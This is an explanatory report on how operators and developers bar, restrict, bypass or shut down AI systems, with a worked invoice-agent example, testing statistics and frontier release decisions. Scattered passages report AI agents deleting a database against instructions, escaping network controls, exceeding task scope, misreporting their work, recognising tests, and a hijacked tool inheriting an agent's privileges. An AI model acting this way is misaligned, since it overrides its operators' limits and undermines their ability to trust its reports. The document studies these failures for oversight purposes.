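# Barring, Restricting and Shutting Down AI Systems That Cannot Be Trusted

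## What it means to bar, restrict, bypass or shut down an AI system

When an AI system is less reliable or less safe than its work demands, the people responsible can respond in four ways. They can bar it from going into use, either entirely or for a given purpose. They can restrict it to certain users, functions, settings or levels of autonomy. They can bypass it, leaving it in place but sending the work to a person or a simpler system. Or they can shut it down, temporarily or permanently.

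Engineers were building emergency stops long before AI. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, give the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Journalists and some lawmakers now use "kill switch" for the equivalent in AI, as in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would require certain companies to keep a means of shutdown. The term fits only shutdown, the last of the four responses, and it suggests that one party controls a single switch. But an AI system usually has at least two parties behind it, often different companies: the operator, who runs the system and can change or end its operation, and the developer, who built the underlying model.

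### An agent that pays invoices

An example with invented figures helps show the differences. A firm receives 10,000 invoices a month. Its clerks cost $7 per invoice, and an AI agent costs $1. An agent is a system that works through a task in steps and acts through other software instead of only producing text. The agent makes a wrong payment once in 2,000 invoices, and the clerks once in 1,000. A wrong payment loses the firm $2,000 on average.

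In an ordinary month, the agent costs $10,000 to run and makes five wrong payments, which lose another $10,000. The clerks cost $70,000 and make ten wrong payments, which lose $20,000. The agent is more accurate and, including these losses, $70,000 a month cheaper.

However, a rare mass failure could lose $1 million before anyone caught it. With 20 working days in a month, the agent pays 500 invoices a day, and 500 wrong payments at the average loss would add up to that amount. One such day would cancel a little over fourteen months of the agent's advantage. Clerks mostly make mistakes one at a time, but a fault in the agent, or in the supplier file it reads, can repeat on every invoice until somebody notices. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as common among agents, with most failures benign and some catastrophic. The firm does not know how rare such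 a day is.

### Four responses to the same agent

Suppose the firm tests the agent and finds that it often accepts forged requests to change a supplier's bank details. If the finance director forbids the agent to make any payments because of this, she has barred it, and the clerks keep handling invoices at $7 each. She could also bar it only for one purpose, such as payments abroad.

Restricting the agent would keep it working within limits. It might pay only long-standing suppliers, or only sums under $500, or it might prepare every payment and leave a clerk to release the money. In a similar example, the Gulf News opinion article *AI's kill switch* points out that a firm can let software review invoices without letting it release money or alter bank details.

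Suppose the agent is already in use and pays one supplier twice. The firm can bypass it by sending the rest of the day's invoices to the clerks while leaving the agent installed, with its settings and bank access intact. A bypass is attractive because the firm can reverse it in minutes, but an agent that keeps its access can still act on anything it has already begun.

A shutdown ends the agent's processes and should also end its access. It can be temporary or permanent. It does not always stop what the agent has already started. Gulf News notes that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system, so the firm has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete.

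One product can combine several of these responses. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, includes a switch that turns off the AI component while the rest of the product keeps running. A built-in guard lets the component operate only under set conditions, and a human expert can approve or override individual decisions. CSIRO's examples include a self-driving minibus from the Chinese company Baidu, on which a staff member can switch to manual driving by braking. This turns off the driving software, but the bus as a whole has only bypassed it and keeps driving. The term "shut down" is therefore unclear unless one specifies whether a model, a component or the whole service stops. While the AI is off, the product is only as good as its non-AI parts.

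A restriction can also turn into a shutdown without anyone planning it, because it can be no narrower than the operator's ability to tell permitted use from forbidden use. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes a Lawfare article by Alan Rozenshtein, reports that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect became a global shutdown. One of the models, Mythos 5, later returned for roughly 100 vetted US institutions. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) treats that settlement as proof that narrower options had existed. That seems right, although vetting 100 institutions takes time that an emergency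 may not allow.

### The NIST wording

The closest thing to an official vocabulary is in the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Under measure MANAGE 2.4 of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation should have working mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems that demonstrate performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended ...", and staff who know they are responsible for doing so.

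Superseding a system means letting something else do its work. NIST's *Manage*, the part of a companion playbook that explains the measure, describes this as "bypassing".

NIST does not define "disengage". In engineering, it ordinarily means uncoupling a running part from whatever it drives, as a clutch uncouples an engine from the wheels. A disengaged invoice agent might still read invoices and draft payments, but the drafts would no longer reach the bank.

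Deactivating a system means switching it off, and NIST pairs the term with "decommissioning", which means retiring a system. Removal can be temporary or permanent, and all three verbs can apply to a model, some components or an entire system.

The framework covers barring in MANAGE 1.1, under which an organisation decides whether a system achieves its intended purpose and whether its development or deployment should go ahead. Restricting appears in the playbook's advice on MANAGE 2.2, which includes business rules that limit a system's outputs in certain contexts. An organisation that prepared only for MANAGE 2.4 could therefore stop a system but might never have considered whether to develop or deploy it.

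The condition "inconsistent with intended use" is a loose guide to when a stop is due. NIST concedes that such performance does not always increase risk. It also lists reasons for a stop that involve no malfunction, such as a system reaching the end of its lifetime or a risk exceeding what the organisation tolerates. The invoice agent could exceed the firm's risk tolerance without changing, if the firm had a bad year and could no longer absorb a $1 million loss. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

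### What "untrustworthy" can mean

An AI system can be untrustworthy without having bad intentions. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* describes a trustworthy system as reliable, safe, secure, fair, explainable, accountable and protective of privacy. A decision to withhold or stop a system can be based on at least five different failings, and a system may have only one of them.

The simplest reason is that the system makes too many errors. How many is too many depends on what the system is compared with. On the invented figures, and leaving aside mass failures, the agent would have to pay one invoice in 250 wrongly, eight times its actual rate, before it lost its cost advantage over the clerks.

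How often an agent fails and how predictably it fails are separate matters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. To tell the two apart, the researchers run each task several times, take the share *p* of successful runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of invoices. One always fails on handwritten invoices, which are a tenth of the total, and never on the rest. Every *p* is then 0 or 1, so the agent scores 1, the maximum. The other has a 10% chance of failing on any invoice, so every *p* is 0.9 and the agent scores 0.64. The firm can use the first agent if it sends handwritten invoices to the clerks. It has no such rule for the second, unless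 the agent's stated confidence shows which payments to check, which Rabanser and colleagues measure separately. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when acting alone. This is a reason to restrict such an agent to supervised work, but only a weak reason to bar it.

A good record may also come from conditions that no longer hold. NIST asks organisations to test under conditions similar to those of actual use, and to document how far the results apply beyond them. If the firm tested its agent on English invoices and then buys a subsidiary in Poland, the rate of one error in 2,000 is no evidence about Polish invoices. Much smaller changes can also matter. Rabanser and colleagues found that models mostly coped with injected technical faults, such as failing tools, but that some did markedly worse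 when the researchers reworded the instructions.

Poor security can make an accurate agent dangerous. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a scenario close to the invoice case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which include changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look legitimate because every action carries the trusted agent's identity. Testing how well the agent reads invoices would not have revealed the weakness.

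The remaining failing is acting beyond what the operator authorised. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In a more serious case in July 2026, which Gulf News reported from OpenAI's account, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Those were research models with reduced safeguards, so the incident is poor evidence about ordinary products. It does show that competence doesn't prevent this failing, since a less capable model would probably not have got out.

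Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing goals at odds with what its user wants, so high reliability scores do not settle the question either. For systems that act on the outside world or retain memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds two dimensions to the assessment, recoverability and governability. In the invoice case, these would mean whether the firm can get its money back and stop the agent.

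### The parts of a deployed system

Whether the firm can stop the agent depends on which parts of the system it controls. A language model by itself only turns input into output. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agentic system as a language model combined with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. All of these need computers to run on and permission to act. Six parts matter most for stopping the agent.

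| Part | What it is | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, learned in training, that determine the model's output | The developer, or anyone with a copy if the developer has released them |
| Inference servers | The computers that run the weights and return the output | The developer or a cloud provider; the operator, if it hosts its own copy |
| Agent software | The program that gives the model its task, keeps its memory and passes its output on to tools | The operator or a software vendor |
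| Tools | Functions the agent can call, such as reading a mailbox or submitting a payment | The operator, often with third-party components |
| Credentials | Keys and tokens with which the agent gains access to other systems | The operator's IT staff and the services that issue them |
| Outside services | The bank, the accounting system, the suppliers' portals | Third parties |

The invoice firm, which rents its model, can stop the agent software, remove tools and revoke credentials. It cannot delete the weights or switch off the servers, and has no reason to, since other customers depend on the same model. The developer can refuse to serve the firm's account but cannot recall a payment from the bank. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control at a given point the "intervention owner", and stress that this may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. *Kill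 switches in artificial intelligence*, by the British industry group NEPIC, says that third-party data centres host nearly all current AI systems, so the simplest way to stop one is to disconnect the user from the data centre. A copy on a local machine is harder to stop.

Withdrawing an agent's credentials limits what it can do even if some of its processes keep running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The vendor claims that the block holds even when an agent tries to evade it.

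Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to run the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the inference service separately where possible, and not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model or the agent software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Running them separately lets an operator cut the link between the agent and its model without relying on the agent's own software.

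When control is divided, people may disagree over who should act. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should press the button when AI is embedded in business software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC wants an organisation to know before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The invoice firm would need at least two people for that last role, someone in its own IT department who can revoke the agent's credentials at night and someone at the bank who can hold a payment already on its way.

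## Judging whether a system is reliable enough to use

The invoice firm could avoid having to stop a bad agent by never connecting it to the bank. To base that decision on evidence, the firm has to name the failure it cares about, choose a standard of comparison, decide what test result will bar the agent, and only then run the test.

An agent has a different error rate for each kind of error, so the firm needs to specify which one it means. The invoice agent might misread a due date, pay a supplier twice or send money to a fraudster. If the firm counts all of these together, its test will mostly measure common errors that cost little, rather than wrong payments, which are the failure that matters here.

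The usual standard is the performance of whoever or whatever does the work now. The clerks pay one invoice in 1,000 wrongly, so an agent that errs less often improves on them. The firm could also compare the two on total cost. That standard is much easier for the agent to meet, because it breaks even with the clerks at one error in 250. An absolute limit makes more sense when a failure would be unacceptable however many mistakes the clerks make. If a $1 million loss would bankrupt the firm, for example, it should bar any system likely to cause one.

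### Testing the invoice agent

Suppose the firm wants to be 95% confident that the agent makes fewer wrong payments than the clerks. The simplest test is a run of payments without an error. If the agent were only as accurate as the clerks, its chance of getting *n* payments right in a row would be 0.999 to the power *n*. The firm wants that chance to be no more than 5%, so *n* must be at least 2,995 (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, rounded up). Statisticians use a shortcut called the "rule of three". Showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in *N* takes about 3*N* trials without a failure.

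At 500 invoices a day, the test takes six working days. The firm can run it without risking money if the agent only prepares payments and the clerks go on making the real ones. Someone has to find out who was right whenever the agent and the clerks disagree, and the comparison won't catch cases where both make the same mistake.

Good agents often fail this test. The agent in the example has a true error rate of one in 2,000 payments, half that of the clerks, but its chance of making 2,995 correct payments in a row is only about 22%, so the firm would bar it almost four times out of five.

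A longer test that allows some errors is fairer. If the firm watches about 19,440 payments and allows up to 12 errors, an agent no better than the clerks will make 19 errors on average and has a 5% chance of passing. An agent that errs once in 2,000 payments will make nine or ten on average and has about an 82% chance of passing. Each percentage is the sum of the chances of making zero errors, one error and so on up to 12. But the test takes 39 working days, almost two months.

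Much of that length comes from requiring proof that the agent is more accurate than the clerks. Testing it against the cost standard of one error in 250 is far quicker. An agent with exactly the error rate in the first column of this table has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Rate the firm wants to rule out | Payments in the test | Errors allowed | Working days | Chance that an agent with one error in 2,000 passes |
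|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 0 | 6 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19,440 | 12 | 39 | 82% |
| 1 in 250 | 748 | 0 | 1.5 | 69% |
| 1 in 250 | 1,185 | 1 | 2.4 | 88% |

Which standard the firm chooses therefore matters more than how refined its test is. The firm can choose the easier standard because it bears the cost of wrong payments itself. A hospital or a carmaker would find it harder to defend a system that costs less than people do but makes more mistakes.

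The firm also has to set the passing standard and the number of attempts in advance. An agent with the same error rate as the clerks has a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests against that rate. If the vendor adjusts a few instructions and tries again after each failure, an agent that never improves has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even if nobody cheats.

### Errors that come together

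All of these figures assume that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong payment doesn't make another more likely. Software errors often aren't. If the 2,995 test invoices come from 300 suppliers, and the agent either always or never misreads a given supplier's layout, the firm has run only about 300 independent trials. By the rule of three, a test with no errors then rules out only error rates above one in 100.

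For the mass failure, the firm should count days instead of payments. The long test covers 39 days, and if none of them has a mass failure, the firm can be 95% confident only that mass failures happen on fewer than about one day in 13.

That is nowhere near enough. One mass failure cancels about 286 working days of the agent's advantage, so the agent is worth using only if mass failures happen less often than once every 286 working days. Showing this by observation alone would take about 860 working days without a mass failure, which is more than three and a half years. The vendor would probably replace the underlying model several times in that period, and the old model's record is weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

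The firm also needs to know how the agent responds to particular faults. It can give the agent a corrupted supplier file, forged requests to change bank details or a bank connection that fails halfway, and see whether the errors multiply. These tests do not show how often a fault will occur, and they cover only faults that somebody thought of. The firm might reasonably find the agent's ordinary error rate acceptable and still refuse to let it make payments without a limit on the daily total.

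### How far a car must drive

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock worked through the same problem for self-driving cars, whose most serious failures are much rarer than wrong payments. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

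This is the clean-run test, and it has the same flaw here as it did for invoices. If the vehicles are better than human drivers but still occasionally kill people, the test distances become impractically long. Kalra and Paddock suppose a true death rate 20% below the human one. A test of 5 billion miles would detect that improvement only half the time. Raising the chance of detecting it to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If the improvement were 5%, the figure would be 215 billion miles. Safer vehicles fail less often, so measuring their failure rate precisely takes longer.

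These numbers are optimistic because they treat the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, partly because cars had improved, so a vehicle that beat the drivers of one year might not beat those of the next. Official figures for lesser accidents are also incomplete. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that they miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. The invoice firm has a similar problem, since its clerks' error rate of one in 1,000 probably includes only the mistakes that somebody found.

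Counting something more common than deaths would reduce the number of miles needed. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) argued that crashes might be the better measure, because seat belts and air bags will go on preventing deaths whoever is driving. He read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. But this again assumes that the cars never crash. Google's test fleet had already been in 11 crashes in roughly 1.3 million miles, most of them too minor to require an official report. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 65 million miles to show a crash rate 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

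Bishop's argument also holds only if self-driving cars' crashes are fatal about as often as human drivers' crashes. A car that avoids most minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a truck at full speed would have a low crash rate but a high death rate. The invoice agent's rare mass failures follow the same pattern.

Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, points out that a fleet of 10,000 vehicles could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. She concludes that widespread deployment will be the true test, and that overly strict standards might prevent it. This is a dilemma, because widespread deployment would make the public part of the experiment. RAND's report recommends pilot studies between the test track and general sale, along with simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and rules that regulators plan from the start to revise.

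### Medical devices that nobody tested on patients

In American medicine, many AI systems reach general use without that middle stage. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI-enabled devices through its 510(k) procedure, which does not require manufacturers to test them prospectively on people. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched all 950 devices on the FDA's list against the agency's recall database in November 2024. It also sorted the devices by whether the FDA's summaries reported a prospective trial, a test on existing patient data or no clinical validation.

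Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Of these, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

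The analysis does not show that testing would have prevented those recalls. Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events, and their products had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early. Another possible explanation is that these companies sell more units, and so have more opportunities to discover a fault. The analysis did not adjust for the number of units in use. It also missed software corrections that manufacturers did not label as recalls. Finally, a recall requires somebody to find a problem, so a faulty device that nobody monitors may never be recalled.

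The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, but it did not dispute any particular one. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, a separate analysis of 903 devices, also found that devices with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. The two studies cover largely the same market, so the second is only partly independent confirmation. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if problems that a trial would have caught are instead being found in the first year of use.

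Lee and colleagues propose either requiring prospective tests or issuing clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. The second option would suit the invoice firm, which could approve the agent for three months and let the approval lapse unless the error count justified renewing it.

### Bars based on capability

Developers can't count failures in this way when deciding whether to release a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. The harms they fear most are too rare to have a measurable rate, and they hope never to observe a single case. They therefore set thresholds based on what a model can do, and require stronger safeguards as its capabilities grow.

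OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model with a High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is at Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at that level on September 1, 2026. This meant the model needed more safeguards but did not bar it, and OpenAI began a limited release two days later.

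A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. It covers risks of severe harm, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It sorts models into three tiers in each of three areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because better tools or prompting might bring out more. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it, which puts the burden of proof on the system, as the invoice test did.

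The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a step where the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether to proceed. In OpenAI's version of this step, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless further measures reduce it enough. If the company accepts the risk, it documents its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold.

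Writing down those conditions is good practice, and few buyers of ordinary business software do it. But OpenAI sets no number for "acceptable", whereas anyone at the invoice firm can check whether the agent made 12 errors or 13. OpenAI's staff make what the framework calls a "holistic judgment". This may be unavoidable for harms without a known rate, but it means others can't easily tell whether a model passed.

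Other developers follow a broadly similar plan. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists commitments to test models at their full capability and to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before safeguards are ready. In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

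OpenAI's thresholds may also change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described this more mildly as a wish to "evolve" the document. In November, OpenAI was still classifying new models as High or Critical.

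### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

A model can be barred because of its behaviour even when its capabilities would not rule it out. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

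*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the release was shelved because the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to the user. In some tests it went beyond its assigned task without checking back, and in some it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model relied on external tools when this was unsafe. It also notes that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model that got around OpenAI's network restrictions during training on September 20.

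The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a difficult task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Similarly, if a payment fails, a persistent invoice agent might look for another way to send the money, when the firm would want it to ask first. A test that rewards completed payments would favour the agent that doesn't ask.

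OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, nearly two months later according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the system card, OpenAI's report of a model's test results. GPT-6.2 Astra and a sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. However, both were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

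Honest reporting was one of the two points on which GPT-6.1 had failed. The new models may report their work much better than GPT-6.1, which OpenAI shelved, or OpenAI may have lowered its standard. Outsiders cannot tell without a numerical threshold or figures for all three versions. The card compares the new models with GPT-6, and the published accounts give no error rates for GPT-6.1.

A second problem in the card affects the value of testing itself. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the scores are less trustworthy. That goes a little far, since recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. But the statistics of the invoice test are valid only if the agent treats test payments like real ones. If it behaved well only when it detected a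 test, its 19,440 correct payments would give the firm no evidence that it would handle the next real payment correctly.

OpenAI's guidelines of September 29 for one stage of training recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests, and set limits that block further progress if they do so too often, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also mention safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star" for AI. In aviation and nuclear power, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. By November 18, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases, and it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release.

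More decisions of this kind may follow. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing Axios, reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic expect that some unreleased models will never reach the public. Neither company has announced a general halt to releases.

### Developers as judges of their own models

OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 under its own rules. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees those decisions. The obvious objection is that leadership also wants revenue from the models. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

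Internal safeguards can also weaken without outsiders knowing. In August, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists. The public has no good way to check which account is right.

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many developers' safety concerns are sincere, but that commercial considerations are also a major factor now that cheaper rivals are catching up. On that view, a conflict of interest need not always favour release, because a company might have reasons to emphasise dangers as well as to play them down.

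In OpenAI's defence, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been most welcome. Because the decision went against its commercial interest, it counts for more than a written promise. But it is a single case, and outsiders know only about the failures a developer discloses or somebody leaks.

Having someone else test the model answers the objection better. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested it in simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it continued even after AISI had told it that anything not listed was out of bounds.

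OpenAI reported the opposite. On one of its internal benchmarks for computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol acted against its instructions or limits in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in only 3.4%, according to Tom's Hardware. Both results can be true, because the tasks differed, AISI ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it cautioned that the model may have suspected a simulation. But a reader who had seen only OpenAI's benchmark would have concluded that the new model was much better at keeping within its limits, the reverse of what AISI's tests suggested. That is a strong argument for having more than one examiner, even if every examiner is honest.

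Outside evaluation also has limits. AISI could report what it found, but OpenAI still decided whether to release GPT-6 Astra. Outside testers also need the developer to give them access to an unreleased model, and a model that recognises other tests may recognise theirs too.

An auditor instead checks whether the developer followed its own rules. An auditor with access to the unpublished results for GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 could establish whether the model released in November met the standard that its predecessor had failed in September. This would work only if OpenAI had written the standard down before it ran the tests.

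## What is lost when a system is not used

A test that keeps out bad systems will also keep out some good ones. The clean-run test, for instance, would bar a sound invoice agent almost four times out of five, and the firm would go on paying clerks seven times as much to do the work less accurately. Stopping a system that is already in use has the same kind of cost. An operator can estimate it by comparing the system with whatever would do the work instead:

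Cost of going without = (value of the system − value of the best fallback) × duration + cost of switching + lasting effects

"Value" means the monthly worth of the work, minus running costs and losses from errors. The best fallback may be a person, an older version of the system or a competitor's product. Switching costs arise when the fallback takes over and again when the system comes back. Lasting effects are those that continue after the stop ends. For example, customers may have left for good, or staff may have lost skills while the system did their work.

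### Two weeks without the invoice agent

A paid invoice is worth the same to the firm whether or not the agent pays it, so only the costs differ. Each month without the agent costs the firm $60,000 in handling and $10,000 in extra wrong payments. The total is $70,000, or $3,500 per working day, before switching costs.

Suppose the firm stops the agent for ten working days and spends $8,000 on overtime and retraining. Its clerks are out of practice, so they now pay one invoice in 800 wrongly instead of one in 1,000.

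| Part of the cost | Calculation | Amount | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expensive handling | 5,000 invoices × $6 | $30,000 | The firm |
| The clerks' usual extra errors | 2.5 × $2,000 | $5,000 | The firm |
| Switching | Overtime and retraining | $8,000 | The firm |
| The clerks' lost practice | 1.25 × $2,000 | $2,500 | The firm |
| Late payments | Not counted | Unknown | The suppliers |
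| Total for the firm | | $45,500 | |

If the clerks fall behind, suppliers wait longer for their money. The firm's total doesn't include the effect of this delay, although it might hurt a small supplier more than $45,500 hurts the firm.

A one-day stop would cost $11,750, about two-thirds of it for switching. Short stops therefore cost much more per day than long ones, which matters when the firm decides how easily an alarm should trigger a stop.

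The calculation has to use what the agent is worth now. An agent that has started to pay one invoice in 250 wrongly is worth no more than the clerks, so the only drawbacks of stopping it are the cost of switching and the lost practice. If it pays one in 100 wrongly, the firm gains $120,000 a month by going back to the clerks.

Even for a healthy agent, $70,000 a month is an upper limit, because it excludes rare mass failures. A $1 million failure once every 572 working days would cost the firm an average of about $1,750 a day and halve the agent's advantage to $35,000 a month. A vendor arguing against a stop would naturally quote the $70,000 figure.

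### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Real losses are harder to measure because people who choose to use an AI tool differ from people who don't. *Beyond Code* (2025), a paper on software developers, notes that the choice may depend on their skill, motivation or the demands of a project. A sudden ban largely avoids this problem because it takes the tool away from everyone at once, for reasons unrelated to their work.

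On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The ban lasted until late April. Two economists at Monash University used the ban to study programmers' output on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They subtracted the change in other European countries' output from the change in Italy's over the same days, to remove the effect of anything that affected all the countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

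*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), released within three weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban, reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. The study used data on more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. But the 50% comes from a single measure, whether a user published a finished version of a program on a given day, and only from users who named an employer or other organisation in their profile. These users published one on about 2.4% of days, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. Their other activity, such as submitting code, showed no statistically significant change, and neither did any measure for users who named no organisation.

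A year later the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It followed over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. Its main result was very different from the earlier paper's, with no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. The chance that a user completed one routine task, closing an "issue" (a reported bug or request), fell by 0.45 percentage points on a given day, from an average of about 1.4%. Less experienced users, however, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes.

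The later version, which no longer leads with the 50% figure, deserves more weight. It covers more users and relies mainly on things programmers do often, whereas they rarely publish a finished version. The economists also repeated the analysis for two periods without a ban and found no similar pattern.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that losing ChatGPT helped beginners because they had been wasting time on its wrong answers. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were incorrect and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They concede that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction, and they had no data on who was using it.

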